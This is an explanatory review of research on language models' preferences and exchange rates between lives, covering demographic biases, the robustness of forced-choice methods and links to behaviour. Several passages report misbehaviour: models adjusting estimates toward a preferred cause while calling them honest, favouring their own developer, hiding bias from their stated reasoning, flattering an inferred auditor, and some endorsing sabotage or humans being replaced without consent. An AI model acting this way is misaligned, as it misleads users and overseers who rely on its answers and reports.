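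A statement such as "GPT-5 values white lives at a twentieth of others" is therefore incomplete without the wording of the question. The rate can also change when the model reasons before answering or makes the choice within a real task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low ranking of white people is the most consistent finding because it held for both illness and deaths, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's did not.

*KillBench*, a test with quite different wording, provides some support for the broader pattern. It has models choose a person to target, so they pick members of favoured groups less often. White Circle found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were slightly more likely to target Americans than Chinese people, which matches GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranking of Chinese people above Americans. Jewish people were consistently among the most favoured, as they were in Gemini 2.5 Flash's and DeepSeek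 V3.1's rankings of religions.

Results on the benchmark also differed between developers. Grok targeted Chinese people the most, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models targeted French and Russian people more than others. The company suggests that Western media coverage or the people who labelled the training data might be responsible, but accepts that it can't use the benchmark to attribute a bias to a single cause. It also warns that the result for Americans and Chinese people may not hold for professions and age groups that it didn't test. Grok's result shows that labels such as "egalitarian" can mislead, because a model can be nearly even between races when it saves people and still single out a nationality when it has to harm someone.

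### The models of 2026

The exchange rates from October 2025 describe models that their developers have since replaced. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 dashboard focuses on four newer models, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The Center also evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The data on people from technology, politics, the media and AI cover all six models, while the data on companies and countries cover the first four. The dashboard also includes sports and Pokémon.

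The Center reports "clear differences in who AIs favor, trust, and want to see succeed", a finding its front page applies to people, companies and countries together. This indicates that the newer models still differ from one another, but we can't tell from it whether the gaps between races or nationalities have narrowed since 2025, because the dashboard measures something else.

The questions about countries, for instance, concern influence and trust. A model could distrust a government and still value its citizens' lives as much as anyone's. So if GPT-5.5 ranked one country far above another, that would not contradict the finding that GPT-5 valued lives equally across countries. Likewise, if Claude Fable 5 ranked countries equally, that would not show that Anthropic had removed the biases arctotherium found in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

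The people board mixes still more kinds of judgement, including whom the model would work for and whom it cares about more. The answers could easily differ, since one might care about a person in trouble without wanting them to gain power. The Center publishes a separate rank for each question as well as the combined results, and the separate ranks are a better basis for comparing two models. In the pair-by-pair files, a "tie" means either that the model switched its answer when the order changed, which suggests indifference or a habit of favoring one position, or that it refused to answer.

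*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested four of the same six models, plus Kimi K3, in seven settings where models work with or on one another. It measured how far each model's behaviour was consistent with concern for other AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most such behaviour, followed by Kimi K3. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to support a subordinate AI agent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did more for models from their own family than for others.

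The last result is hard to connect to GPT-4o's high valuation of its own wellbeing, though the two look similar. GPT-4o was choosing between hypothetical gains for itself and for people, while the newer models were treating other AI systems well or badly during a task. Cassel and colleagues also call the newer models' regard for other AI systems "apparent", because a model might help another agent for reasons unrelated to that agent's welfare.

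### Agreement about the future of AI

Models look much more alike when the questions concern the long-term future. For *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, Gundlach (2026) gave models from several developers strategic choices in November 2026, some about running a leading AI company and others about allocating charitable funding. The models' preferences were surprisingly similar on many of the questions.

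Not all of the shared preferences were reassuring. The models were relatively open to futures in which digital minds replace biological humans, in some cases even without the humans' consent. They also generally accepted people handing decisions over to AI if the welfare gain was large enough. But they mostly rejected bargains with rogue AI systems, and they favoured a world with several centres of power over one dominated by a single actor.

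The models' disagreements were partly a matter of degree, because they required different gains in welfare before accepting such a future. They disagreed more sharply about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out, and about how to enforce a pause in AI development. Some endorsed extreme measures, including sabotage, to prevent perceived threats from AI.

Gundlach describes the work as exploratory. It took about two weeks and was designed to cost less than $20 to run. Language models wrote the code, and one of them also refined the wording of the questions. Gundlach has not yet tested how robust the answers are. Wording had a large effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a reason not to rely on any single answer until that testing is done.

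*Do LLMs Have Desires?* fitted utilities to the choices a broader range of recent models made between pairs of options, and also found generally similar preferences. All of the models tended to prefer saving more lives over fewer, and human lives over animal lives.

This is compatible with the wide differences that arctotherium found. Two models that agree on the many easy choices in a mixed list will have similar utilities overall, even if they disagree about Nigerians and Americans, or skilled and undocumented immigrants. Questions within a single category remove the easy choices and make these disagreements visible. A developer who wants to know whether a model has an unusual leaning should therefore compare it with other models one category at a time.

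### Which figures can be compared

The table below gives the spread between the most and least favoured groups, or the nearest published figure. Rows with the same letter in the last column used the same wording and the same set of groups, so their ratios can be compared, but only roughly, because models also differ in how strongly they respond to quantity. "None" marks a result that can't validly be compared with any other row. All the ratios come from arctotherium except GPT-4o's, which comes from Mazeika and colleagues.

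| Model | Date | Wording | Category | Spread | Comparable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | February 2025 | Deaths or terminal illness (accounts differ) | Country | Nigerian to American, about 20 to 1 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Race | South Asian to white, 18 to 1 | A |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Race | South Asian to white, about 17 to 1 | A |
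| GPT-5 | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Race | Nonwhite to white, about 20 to 1 | A |
| GPT-5 Mini | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Race | Middle Eastern to white, 25 to 1 | A |
| GPT-5 Nano | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Race | South Asian to white, almost 100 to 1 | A |
| Kimi K2 | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Race | South Asian to white, 799 to 1 | A |
| Grok 4 Fast | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Race | Near 1 to 1 | A |
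| Gemini 2.5 Flash | October 2025 | Healthy life-years | Race | Nonwhite to white, about 2 to 1 | None |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Sex | Woman to man, about 1.5 to 1 | B |
| GPT-5 Mini | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Sex | Woman to man, 4.35 to 1 | B |
| GPT-5 Nano | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Sex | Woman to man, 12 to 1 | B |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Immigration status | Undocumented immigrant to ICE agent, about 7,000 to 1 | C |
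| GPT-5 | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Immigration status | Legal immigrant to ICE agent, 33 to 1 | C |
| Grok 4 Fast | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Immigration status | Undocumented immigrant to ICE agent, 1.3 to 1 | C |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Country | Nigerian to French, 1.33 to 1 | D |
| Kimi K2 | October 2025 | Terminal illness | Country | Nigerian to American, under 2 to 1 | D |
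| GPT-5 | October 2025 | Deaths | Country | Near 1 to 1 | E |
| GPT-5 Nano | October 2025 | Deaths | Country | Pakistani to American, almost 50 to 1, with China left out | E |
| Six models on the Center for AI Safety dashboard | 2026 | Trust, influence, support and care | People, companies, countries | Rankings, no exchange rates | None |
| Models in Gundlach's evaluation | November 2026 | Strategic scenarios | The future of AI | Broad agreement, no exchange rates | None |

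## Whether the choices come from one stable preference

All these figures depend on the assumption that a model has one underlying ranking, which its choices reveal with some noise. If that is wrong, a developer who brings an exchange rate back to even may have changed only the answers to one kind of question. Critics doubt the assumption because models sometimes pick by position instead of content, and because the standard question may not be about the value of lives. Models can also choose differently when the surrounding task changes, and some sets of choices fit no single ranking.

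### Always picking "A"

Mazeika and colleagues examined pairs where a model had no clear favourite, meaning neither outcome won 70% of the replies. In these cases, the model often gave the same letter even when the order of the outcomes was swapped. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". The models may not have been comparing the outcomes at all.

One explanation is that a model repeats one letter to show indifference when the question doesn't let it decline. For example, when GPT-4o chooses between a car and $3,000, it answers "A" in both orders. In either order, it picks the money if the sum rises to $10,000 and the car if the sum falls to $1,000, so the letter decides only when the model values the two options about equally. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities more accurate on held-out choices for a wide range of models, and larger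 models repeated a letter less often.

The example is good evidence that GPT-4o compares the outcomes, but weaker evidence that picking "A" in both orders signals indifference. A model with a fixed bias towards "A" would behave the same way, because the bias would determine its choice when the outcomes were close in value but not when they were far apart. Averaging over the two orders would also improve the fit for such a model, since each outcome is labelled "A" once and the bias favours both equally.

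The two explanations imply different preference strengths. Suppose a model prefers outcome x to outcome y by an amount equal to the noise in its choices. With no pull towards either label, it picks x 84% of the time. If we add a pull towards "A" that is twice as large as the noise, it picks x almost every time x comes first but only 16% of the time when x comes second. Averaging the two orders preserves the direction of the preference but understates its size, because the average is 58%, which is close to a tie.

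Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o a more direct way to express indifference. They asked it to compare lives from the same 11 countries as the original chart, in every pairing and in both directions, on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair. When they removed the midpoint and left four options, the model again favoured some countries over others. They conclude that such outputs largely result from how researchers ask, and that calling them deeply ingrained biases risks blaming the model for the design of the test.

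That conclusion goes further than the result. If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries, its four-point ratings should have cancelled out across the two directions, as they did for the car and the $3,000, but they didn't. The neutral answers look more like the denials it gives when asked outright whose lives matter more. It endorses equality when it can but still leans one way when it has to pick. The lean could be slight, however. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not fit utility curves, so their four-point results can't confirm a rate of 20 to 1 or any other number.

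Which format is more informative depends on how people will use the model. Forced choices are closer to the situation of a program that ranks patients for treatment, since it has to put somebody first. A chatbot asked about the worth of different nationalities can decline to rank them.

Khan and colleagues also tested smaller format changes on five models, using 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the answer scale or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey data. Surveys of this kind usually ask each question in one format, so forced choices asked in both orders have an advantage over them.

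### News about the world or the value of a life

Critics online have objected that asking a model which state of the world it prefers really means asking which news it would prefer to hear. They argue that news of a rescue also includes information about why people needed rescuing.

One critic illustrates the point with malaria. News that doctors saved a Nigerian from malaria is mostly good, because we already knew that malaria is common in Nigeria. News that doctors saved an American from malaria may make us worry about an outbreak in the United States. Someone who valued the two lives equally could reasonably prefer the first piece of news, but the fitted utilities would record this as a preference for Nigerian lives.

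Mantas Mazeika, the lead author, replied that the team had deliberately designed the question so that the model would judge each outcome against an assumed baseline rather than decide who lives. But he thought the malaria example was irrelevant to his results, because terminal illness kills people in every country and so learning of it adds little information. His team had also tried adding that the patients "would otherwise die", to check that the models weren't responding to differences in healthcare. He reported that the sizes of the utilities changed little.

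The critic, however, had found that the gaps between countries became much smaller when he spelled out, in somewhat different words, that the model could have only one of the two outcomes. Both observations could be correct because the wordings differed, but together they leave the original rates in doubt. Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that each model can assume its own baseline, so utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable.

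Inferences about the world can't explain all of these results. In arctotherium's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued saving "illegal aliens" very differently from saving "undocumented immigrants", although the two labels imply much the same state of the world. This counts against the critics' explanation for this category. It also gives little support to the ordinary reading of an exchange rate, because a model that weighed lives in any familiar sense would not react so strongly to a label.

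### Answering at once and reasoning first

In the same discussion, Mazeika said the team would soon add results showing that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when a model reasons before it answers. He compared the difference to psychologists' distinction between fast, intuitive judgement and slow, deliberate thought. He also agreed that a model does not have a single utility function.

This would matter a lot because the best-known exchange rates all come from models that answered immediately, while many current models reason before answering by default. But the team does not appear to have published the results. The NeurIPS 2025 conference version of *Utility Engineering* includes robustness checks for language, wording, option labels and several other features, but not for reasoning. Without the data, we don't know which models Mazeika meant or how close to 1 the rates came.

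Even a rate close to 1 could have two explanations. Reasoning might weaken the model's preference between groups, or it might make the model more sensitive to the number of people. Greater sensitivity to numbers would lower the rate even if the model's choices at equal numbers stayed the same. To tell these apart, researchers would have to report how often the reasoning model still favours one group when the numbers are equal.

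A hiring experiment by Khan and colleagues shows that reasoning can shift judgements in a more realistic task. They took cover letters from technology applicants and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in two opposing cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Five models then rated the pairs, with or without giving a rationale first. Asking for a rationale changed the ratings greatly when the styles differed in long-term versus short-term orientation (an effect of 0.770 on their measure), but hardly at all when they differed in attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). So a developer can't reliably predict reasoning's effect on one bias from its effect on another, or assume that reasoning will even out every bias.

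### When the choice is part of a task

Most people encounter a model's preferences while it is doing a task for them. Trhlik and colleagues studied this with more than 1.2 million choices by five models: two Llama models, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They posed the question on its own and in four other contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. A line before the options set the task, and a line after them told the model to reason within that task before choosing.

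In one of the two experiments, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Some traits were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and others had an objective answer, such as life expectancy. Changing the task significantly changed the choices in 37% of the comparisons between two contexts. The figure was also 37% for the larger Llama model alone. On that model, rephrasing the question significantly changed the choices in 10% of comparisons. Changing the randomness of the model's sampling did so in 5%, which is about what chance alone would produce at the usual 5% significance threshold.

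Compared with its own average over all five contexts, every model favoured Global South countries more when writing a video script and Global North countries more when answering the bare question. An audit that uses only bare questions would therefore make these models look more favourable to the Global North than they are in other work.

The other experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes, including lives saved in seven regions of the world, sums of money, animals, benefits to AI systems and global catastrophes. The overall order was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

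Neither number is a good summary by itself. The correlation is high partly because this list, like the original one, contains many easy comparisons. The 60.8% counts an outcome as unstable if it moved between any two of the five contexts, which gives each outcome ten chances to qualify. Between individual pairs of contexts, 21.9% of the rank changes were significant, and the average outcome moved two and a half places out of 50.

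Rankings were less stable among outcomes about human life, which is where the published biases are. For these outcomes, the rank correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71. It was only 0.42 for Qwen, so that model's regional preferences in one task would be a poor guide to its preferences in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.96, but it was still the most sensitive model overall because whole groups of outcomes moved relative to one another. It sometimes ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in a given region. This happened for six of the seven regions when it wrote a school essay, two when it wrote a video script, and none in the other three contexts.

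The 2.47-fold shift in exchange rates measures the full range over five contexts. For every pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest ratio of utilities found in any context by the smallest, then took the median of the results and averaged it over the models. A typical shift between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55-fold. The rate between money and human life had a median range of 1.89-fold. For one pair in ten, the range was above 22-fold, but some of these extreme values may come from outcomes with a utility close to zero, where a small change in the denominator produces a large change in the ratio.

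These results seem to contradict the original robustness checks, but the two tested different things. Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording, punctuation and option labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and found that the utilities remained highly correlated. Putting the question after long records of software repairs also had little effect, but this showed only that irrelevant text has little effect on the preferences. In the later study, the choice was part of the work. The original checks also compared whole lists of utilities, and a high correlation between lists can hide a change in the order of countries.

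The tasks may have changed the models' predictions about what a reader wants without changing their preferences. A model writing a Reddit post may pick what it predicts a Reddit user would say, and in the video script it has to speak as the user. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish this explanation from a change in preferences. The distinction matters for understanding the model's inner workings, but a news reader gets an article containing the model's choice either way.

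### Asking in another language

Mazeika and colleagues also translated their questions from English into six other languages, and the utilities again correlated strongly across languages. Later work has found larger differences between languages, mostly on social and religious questions.

*Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* (March 2026), an independent test, had two GPT-5.4 models and two Claude 4.6 models rate topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they were for society. Prompts in Arabic generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion and raised those for religion. Scores for democracy, free speech and gender equality changed comparatively little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored nearly every topic between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times.

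The test was small, with four languages and 20 replies per question, and a translated word may carry a different meaning. It also used ratings, so it can't show how an exchange rate would change. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) reduced the translation problem by using questions that professional survey teams had already translated for the European Values Study. It tested more than 30 open models on 5,760 versions of each question, covering eight languages, every order of the five answers, two kinds of option label and three ways of ending the prompt.

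Only seven models gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. The most consistent, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, reached 59%, or 77% when Labat and colleagues merged the answers into agree, neutral and disagree. All the consistent models gave different answers in different languages, but only to certain questions. On others they agreed almost completely across languages. A developer who checks only a few translated questions could therefore easily misjudge how much language matters, depending on which questions they choose.

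The direction of the effect also varies between models. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared answers to personal dilemmas from users in different countries. It found that Claude gave more collectivist advice when the prompt was in the user's native language, while Gemini gave more individualist advice. GPT-5.4's advice changed with the user's stated country but not with the language. According to hilaryan in *One Model, Many Personalities*, Anthropic has also reported that Claude varies by language, with the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic.

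The Argument, an online magazine, found that models tend to express liberal and secular values even in languages whose speakers mostly don't share them. When asked whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else, the models often refused, but those that answered typically agreed strongly. Only 12% of people in the World Values Survey strongly agree. This fits the results on writing tasks, where context changed the models' answers but the broad pattern remained.

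### One ranking or several

Even within one language and one task, a model's choices may not come from a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If one ranking with uniform noise produced these choices, A must be further above C than B is, so the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, when P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half,

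P(A over C) ≥ max[P(A over B), P(B over C)].

They had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four categories. Two categories had factual answers: the populations of US cities and the half-lives of atomic isotopes. The others were jokes and the Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a runaway car must kill one of two people. For each set of three items, they measured how far the choices fell short of the condition. In nearly all cases, the average shortfall was significantly larger than noise alone would produce. It remained significant when they analysed each wording and each order of the options separately, so position bias can't account for it.

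The result is a serious problem for methods that assume equal noise, including the Bradley-Terry model behind the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. It is less damaging to Mazeika and colleagues' method, which gives every outcome its own noise. If A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is 0.3 for A and B but 3 for C, the model picks A over B 99% of the time, B over C 63% of the time and A over C only 75% of the time. These choices break the condition even though they come from a single ranking.

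However, unequal noise can't produce a cycle, in which a model usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Chawla and colleagues report one in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models they tested. But many comparisons in their mixed list are easy, which makes cycles less likely.

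Cycles in a model's choices can come from a mixture of rankings rather than from errors. Suppose a model ranks the options A, B, C in a third of its replies, B, C, A in another third and C, A, B in the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but A beats B in two thirds of replies, B beats C in two thirds and C beats A in two thirds. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in the eighteenth century. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models could mix rankings because they learn from millions of writers and many annotators with conflicting values.

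Their statistical model has several sets of scores, which they call components. For each reply, it draws component k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ the choice is then a coin toss, and otherwise it follows the Bradley-Terry formula with that component's scores θ:

Pₖ(i over j) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ).

Chawla and colleagues summarise the fit with an effective number of components, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). Two equally common components give 2, while a 90/10 split gives about 1.4. The mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did. An asterisk in the table marks an estimate that they flag as unreliable because the fit converged poorly.

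| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
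| Humans | 2.57 | | | |

On the moral dilemmas, one ranking was enough to describe the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B, while GPT-OSS 20B's choices required almost four. The human figure was 2.57, and it comes from a group of volunteers, who would be expected to disagree with one another. GPT-OSS 20B's choices were therefore more divided, on this measure, than those of the whole group. Gemma 4 31B's choices were less uniform for jokes, where they required about three rankings.

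It took nearly five components to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about which city is bigger, a question with a right answer and no moral content. Those components more likely reflect different ways of guessing than separate systems of values. In tests on simulated data, the procedure recovered up to four components well but was less reliable at five, so counts above four are the least certain. None of the seven models was among the strongest available, and for the two newest, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, only about one component was necessary in several categories.

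The same average preference can come from a constant leaning or from a mixture of behaviours. Suppose a model treats two nationalities equally in 80% of its replies and always favours one of them in the other 20%. It picks the favoured nationality 60% of the time, as would a model with a slight but constant leaning. Both models would give the same exchange rate, but one user in five would get a completely one-sided answer from the first. A developer would need to look at the distribution of replies to know which problem they had.

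### Orderings, directions and exact rates

These objections apply least to the broad orderings. Models consistently rank very good outcomes above very bad ones across wordings, languages and tasks, and averaging over both orders of the options removes much of the effect of position. But this finding is the least useful for studying bias, because the disputed preferences are between members of one category, such as two nationalities.

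The direction of a bias is more credible when it recurs under different conditions. GPT-4o's unequal treatment of countries reappeared on a four-point scale, so the original template probably didn't create it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked white people last on both illness and deaths. Many other published biases were tested with only one wording, in English, without reasoning or a surrounding task. Changing one of those conditions can change the direction considerably, as it did in Qwen's regional rankings.

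An exact exchange rate depends on the question, task, language and reasoning setting as well as the model, so it is not a fixed property of the model. We have no grounds for treating the bare question as the neutral case. Exchange rates can still be useful for comparisons where only the training differs. If training lowers a rate from 10:1 to 2:1 on the same questions, it has clearly changed something, but we would need a separate measurement to tell whether the model would also treat the two groups more equally in a news article.

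## Whether measured preferences show in what models do

Suppose a company uses a language model to choose between job applicants. If the model picks one nationality over another in 60% of otherwise equal cases, that group gets 2,000 more jobs than the other over 10,000 such decisions. A preference that appears only when a researcher demands "A" or "B" does much less harm. The difference also matters for control, because a developer who equalizes an exchange rate has achieved little if the rate didn't affect the model's work.

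### Matching written answers to fitted utilities

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their fitted utilities also predict what models write in free text. They asked open questions, such as which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire, and counted how often the model named the option with the highest utility. The largest models did so for more than 60% of the questions. This share was higher in models that scored better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (a correlation of 87.3%).

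Whether 60% is high depends on the number of options, since a random pick would match 50% of the time with two options but 10% with ten. The score may also understate how closely the model's answers follow its measured utilities, because naming the second-best option counts as a miss even if the model values the top two almost equally. Still, the result suggests that the utilities are not just a product of the A-or-B format.

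Asking a model to name a painting gives weaker evidence about conduct, because the choice is still hypothetical and the question asks outright for a preference, which most users don't do. Even under these conditions, smaller models' answers often didn't match their measured utilities. Llama 3.1 8B gave its highest-utility answer 36.6% of the time, and 30.0% after Mazeika and colleagues had trained it on the choices of their simulated citizen assembly. They conclude that the training mostly preserved the model's use of its utilities. But with a match rate that low, a developer who changes a model's forced choices can't assume that its written answers will change too.

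### Advice and refusals

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models from two unnamed companies. Each model compared every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, which produced a ranking. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give to. The models' advice produced almost the same rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user wanted to divide $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

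Although the models were not told to act on their preferences, asking which charity a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one to give to. A model that prefers a charity because it expects the charity to do more good ought to recommend it. Slama and colleagues also acknowledge that describing the decision as subjective in the prompt may have invited the models to use their own preferences. The rank correlations do not show whether the leanings were equally strong in both settings.

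All five models also refused to give donation advice more often for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. Three of them also gave different reasons for refusing. They said the choice was a personal one in 96–99% of refusals for their favourite recipients, but in only 51–61% for their least favourite. Users can't detect these patterns from a single refusal.

### Answers that preferences should not affect

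*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looked for models' preferences in answers where the user had asked the model to leave them out or had no reason to want them. In one test, models rated 100 weekend activities in Los Angeles. In a new conversation, a group of friends asked the model to pick between two of the activities completely at random. The higher GPT-5.5 had rated an activity, the more often it picked it, with a correlation of 0.82. When the model could check a clock as a source of randomness, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often read the time before deciding which times would stand for which activity. With a coin-flip tool, the correlation was 0.14.

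Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias in this test at their maximum reasoning setting, but were strongly biased at lower settings. The preference ratings may also partly reflect what a model would rate as good for the user. Betley and colleagues collected those ratings separately. The preference ratings usually predicted the models' picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to rule this out.

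In another test, a user with an interesting job had a better-paid but duller offer, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's replies cited a study of how employees can reshape their jobs, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Claude mentioned a possible conflict of interest in just over half of its replies about an Anthropic offer, while the other models almost never mentioned one. OpenAI's models showed no bias towards their own company, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

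A moral preference can change a model's numerical estimates. Betley and colleagues asked models how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and told them that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. A model unaffected by the donation would land on that side half the time. On this and similar questions, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. The Claude models often revised their estimates until the figures crossed the threshold, while still describing the estimate as honest in their reasoning.

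The career and giraffe tests show that something like a preference affects ordinary answers, but they don't show that a forced-choice score would have predicted that effect. In those tests, Betley and colleagues inferred the preference from the biased answers themselves. They measured preferences separately beforehand only in the test of activities.

For hiring, Betley and colleagues cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that models favoured female and Black candidates in realistic evaluations without mentioning it in their reasoning. This bias runs in the same direction as arctotherium's exchange rates for race and sex. The agreement is suggestive, but a proper test would measure exchange rates and hiring decisions in the same models.

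### Effort on other work

Preferences have much less effect on how well a model performs an unrelated task. Slama and colleagues gave their five models yes-or-no reading questions and said that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%, a difference of about 64 answers out of 9,427. Longer tasks that required tools showed no effect, but the test had 69 tasks and ten recipients and could have missed a small one.

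Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models write better for outcomes they prefer. Their seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a contest whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Each prompt had two versions, one promising an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other promising one from the bottom third. A panel of language models compared the two entries without knowing what either prompt had promised, and chose the one written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

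The panel could tell better work from worse, since entries won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman simply urged the models to do well. Entries written for harmful outcomes were worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no stated outcome. But the size of the utility gap made no difference, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a contest with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result.

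These models had worrying preferences. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiment, reports that in their choices they ranked people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. Yet the models did not write noticeably worse when the beneficiaries were people they ranked low. A model that writes equally well for everyone can still favor some groups when recommending which patient to treat, so Zhou and Ackerman go too far in concluding that such preferences are not necessarily a safety concern.

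One result seems to contradict theirs. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send bitcoin to a named recipient using a tool that always returned an error. The more a model said it liked donations to that recipient, the more times it tended to try before giving up. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This may be because the recipient was part of the task in this experiment, whereas in the writing contest it was a prize for work on something else. Trying again also takes no skill, only a decision to continue. If this explanation is right, preferences mainly affect decisions about the preferred thing itself, such as whether to recommend it or keep trying to pay it. But the models may also have given up sooner on payments that looked improper, out of caution rather than dislike of the recipient.

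### Political writing

Writing can be biased without being lower in quality. Phan and colleagues gave models matched requests for favourable and critical pieces on each topic in 50 political pairs, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. GPT-5.5 judged how evenly each model treated the two sides, using a list of 38 biasing techniques, such as leaving out context and presenting a group's most extreme members as typical.

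A score of 100% would mean no detected asymmetry. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest among existing frontier models, at 47.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%. Other judges ranked the models in the same order, so GPT-5.5's own leanings as a judge probably don't explain the ranking. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, and offered to criticise particular doctrines and movements instead. Either reply might seem reasonable on its own.

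The Center for AI Safety, where most of the team works, says hidden preferences "can resurface as downstream political manipulation". Phan and colleagues did not test whether the models with the most uneven forced choices also write the most uneven prose, so the evidence for a link is indirect. It comes from training Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on roughly 1,000 prompts, with rewards for helpful and balanced political writing. The model's exchange rates between lives also moved towards equality, although the training did not target them. On a logarithmic scale, their distance from equal valuation fell by 24% to 67% in the four categories tested.

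This suggests that the biases in the forced choices and the writing have a common source. However, the training may have taught the model a general tendency to treat paired things alike, which would reduce bias in both measures even if the original biases were unconnected. The direction of the bias also differed from most published results. Before training, Qwen3-14B valued every nonwhite group below white people, the reverse of what arctotherium found in most larger models.

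### Predicting use from a score

Forced-choice scores predict direct recommendations well, at least for donations. They predict effort on unrelated work poorly, and there is little evidence on whether they predict decisions about race or nationality. Predictions can fail even when the model has something at stake within a game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers to direct questions and uses them to predict the final round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model kept for itself. Errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied in size with the game and the model.

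A model's answers may also depend on who it guesses is asking. Fixed questionnaires usually place frontier models on the political left, and Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that this is partly because models tell the presumed auditor what they want to hear. If so, a conservative user might get different answers. This adds to the problem Trhlik and colleagues found, that exchange rates shift with the task.

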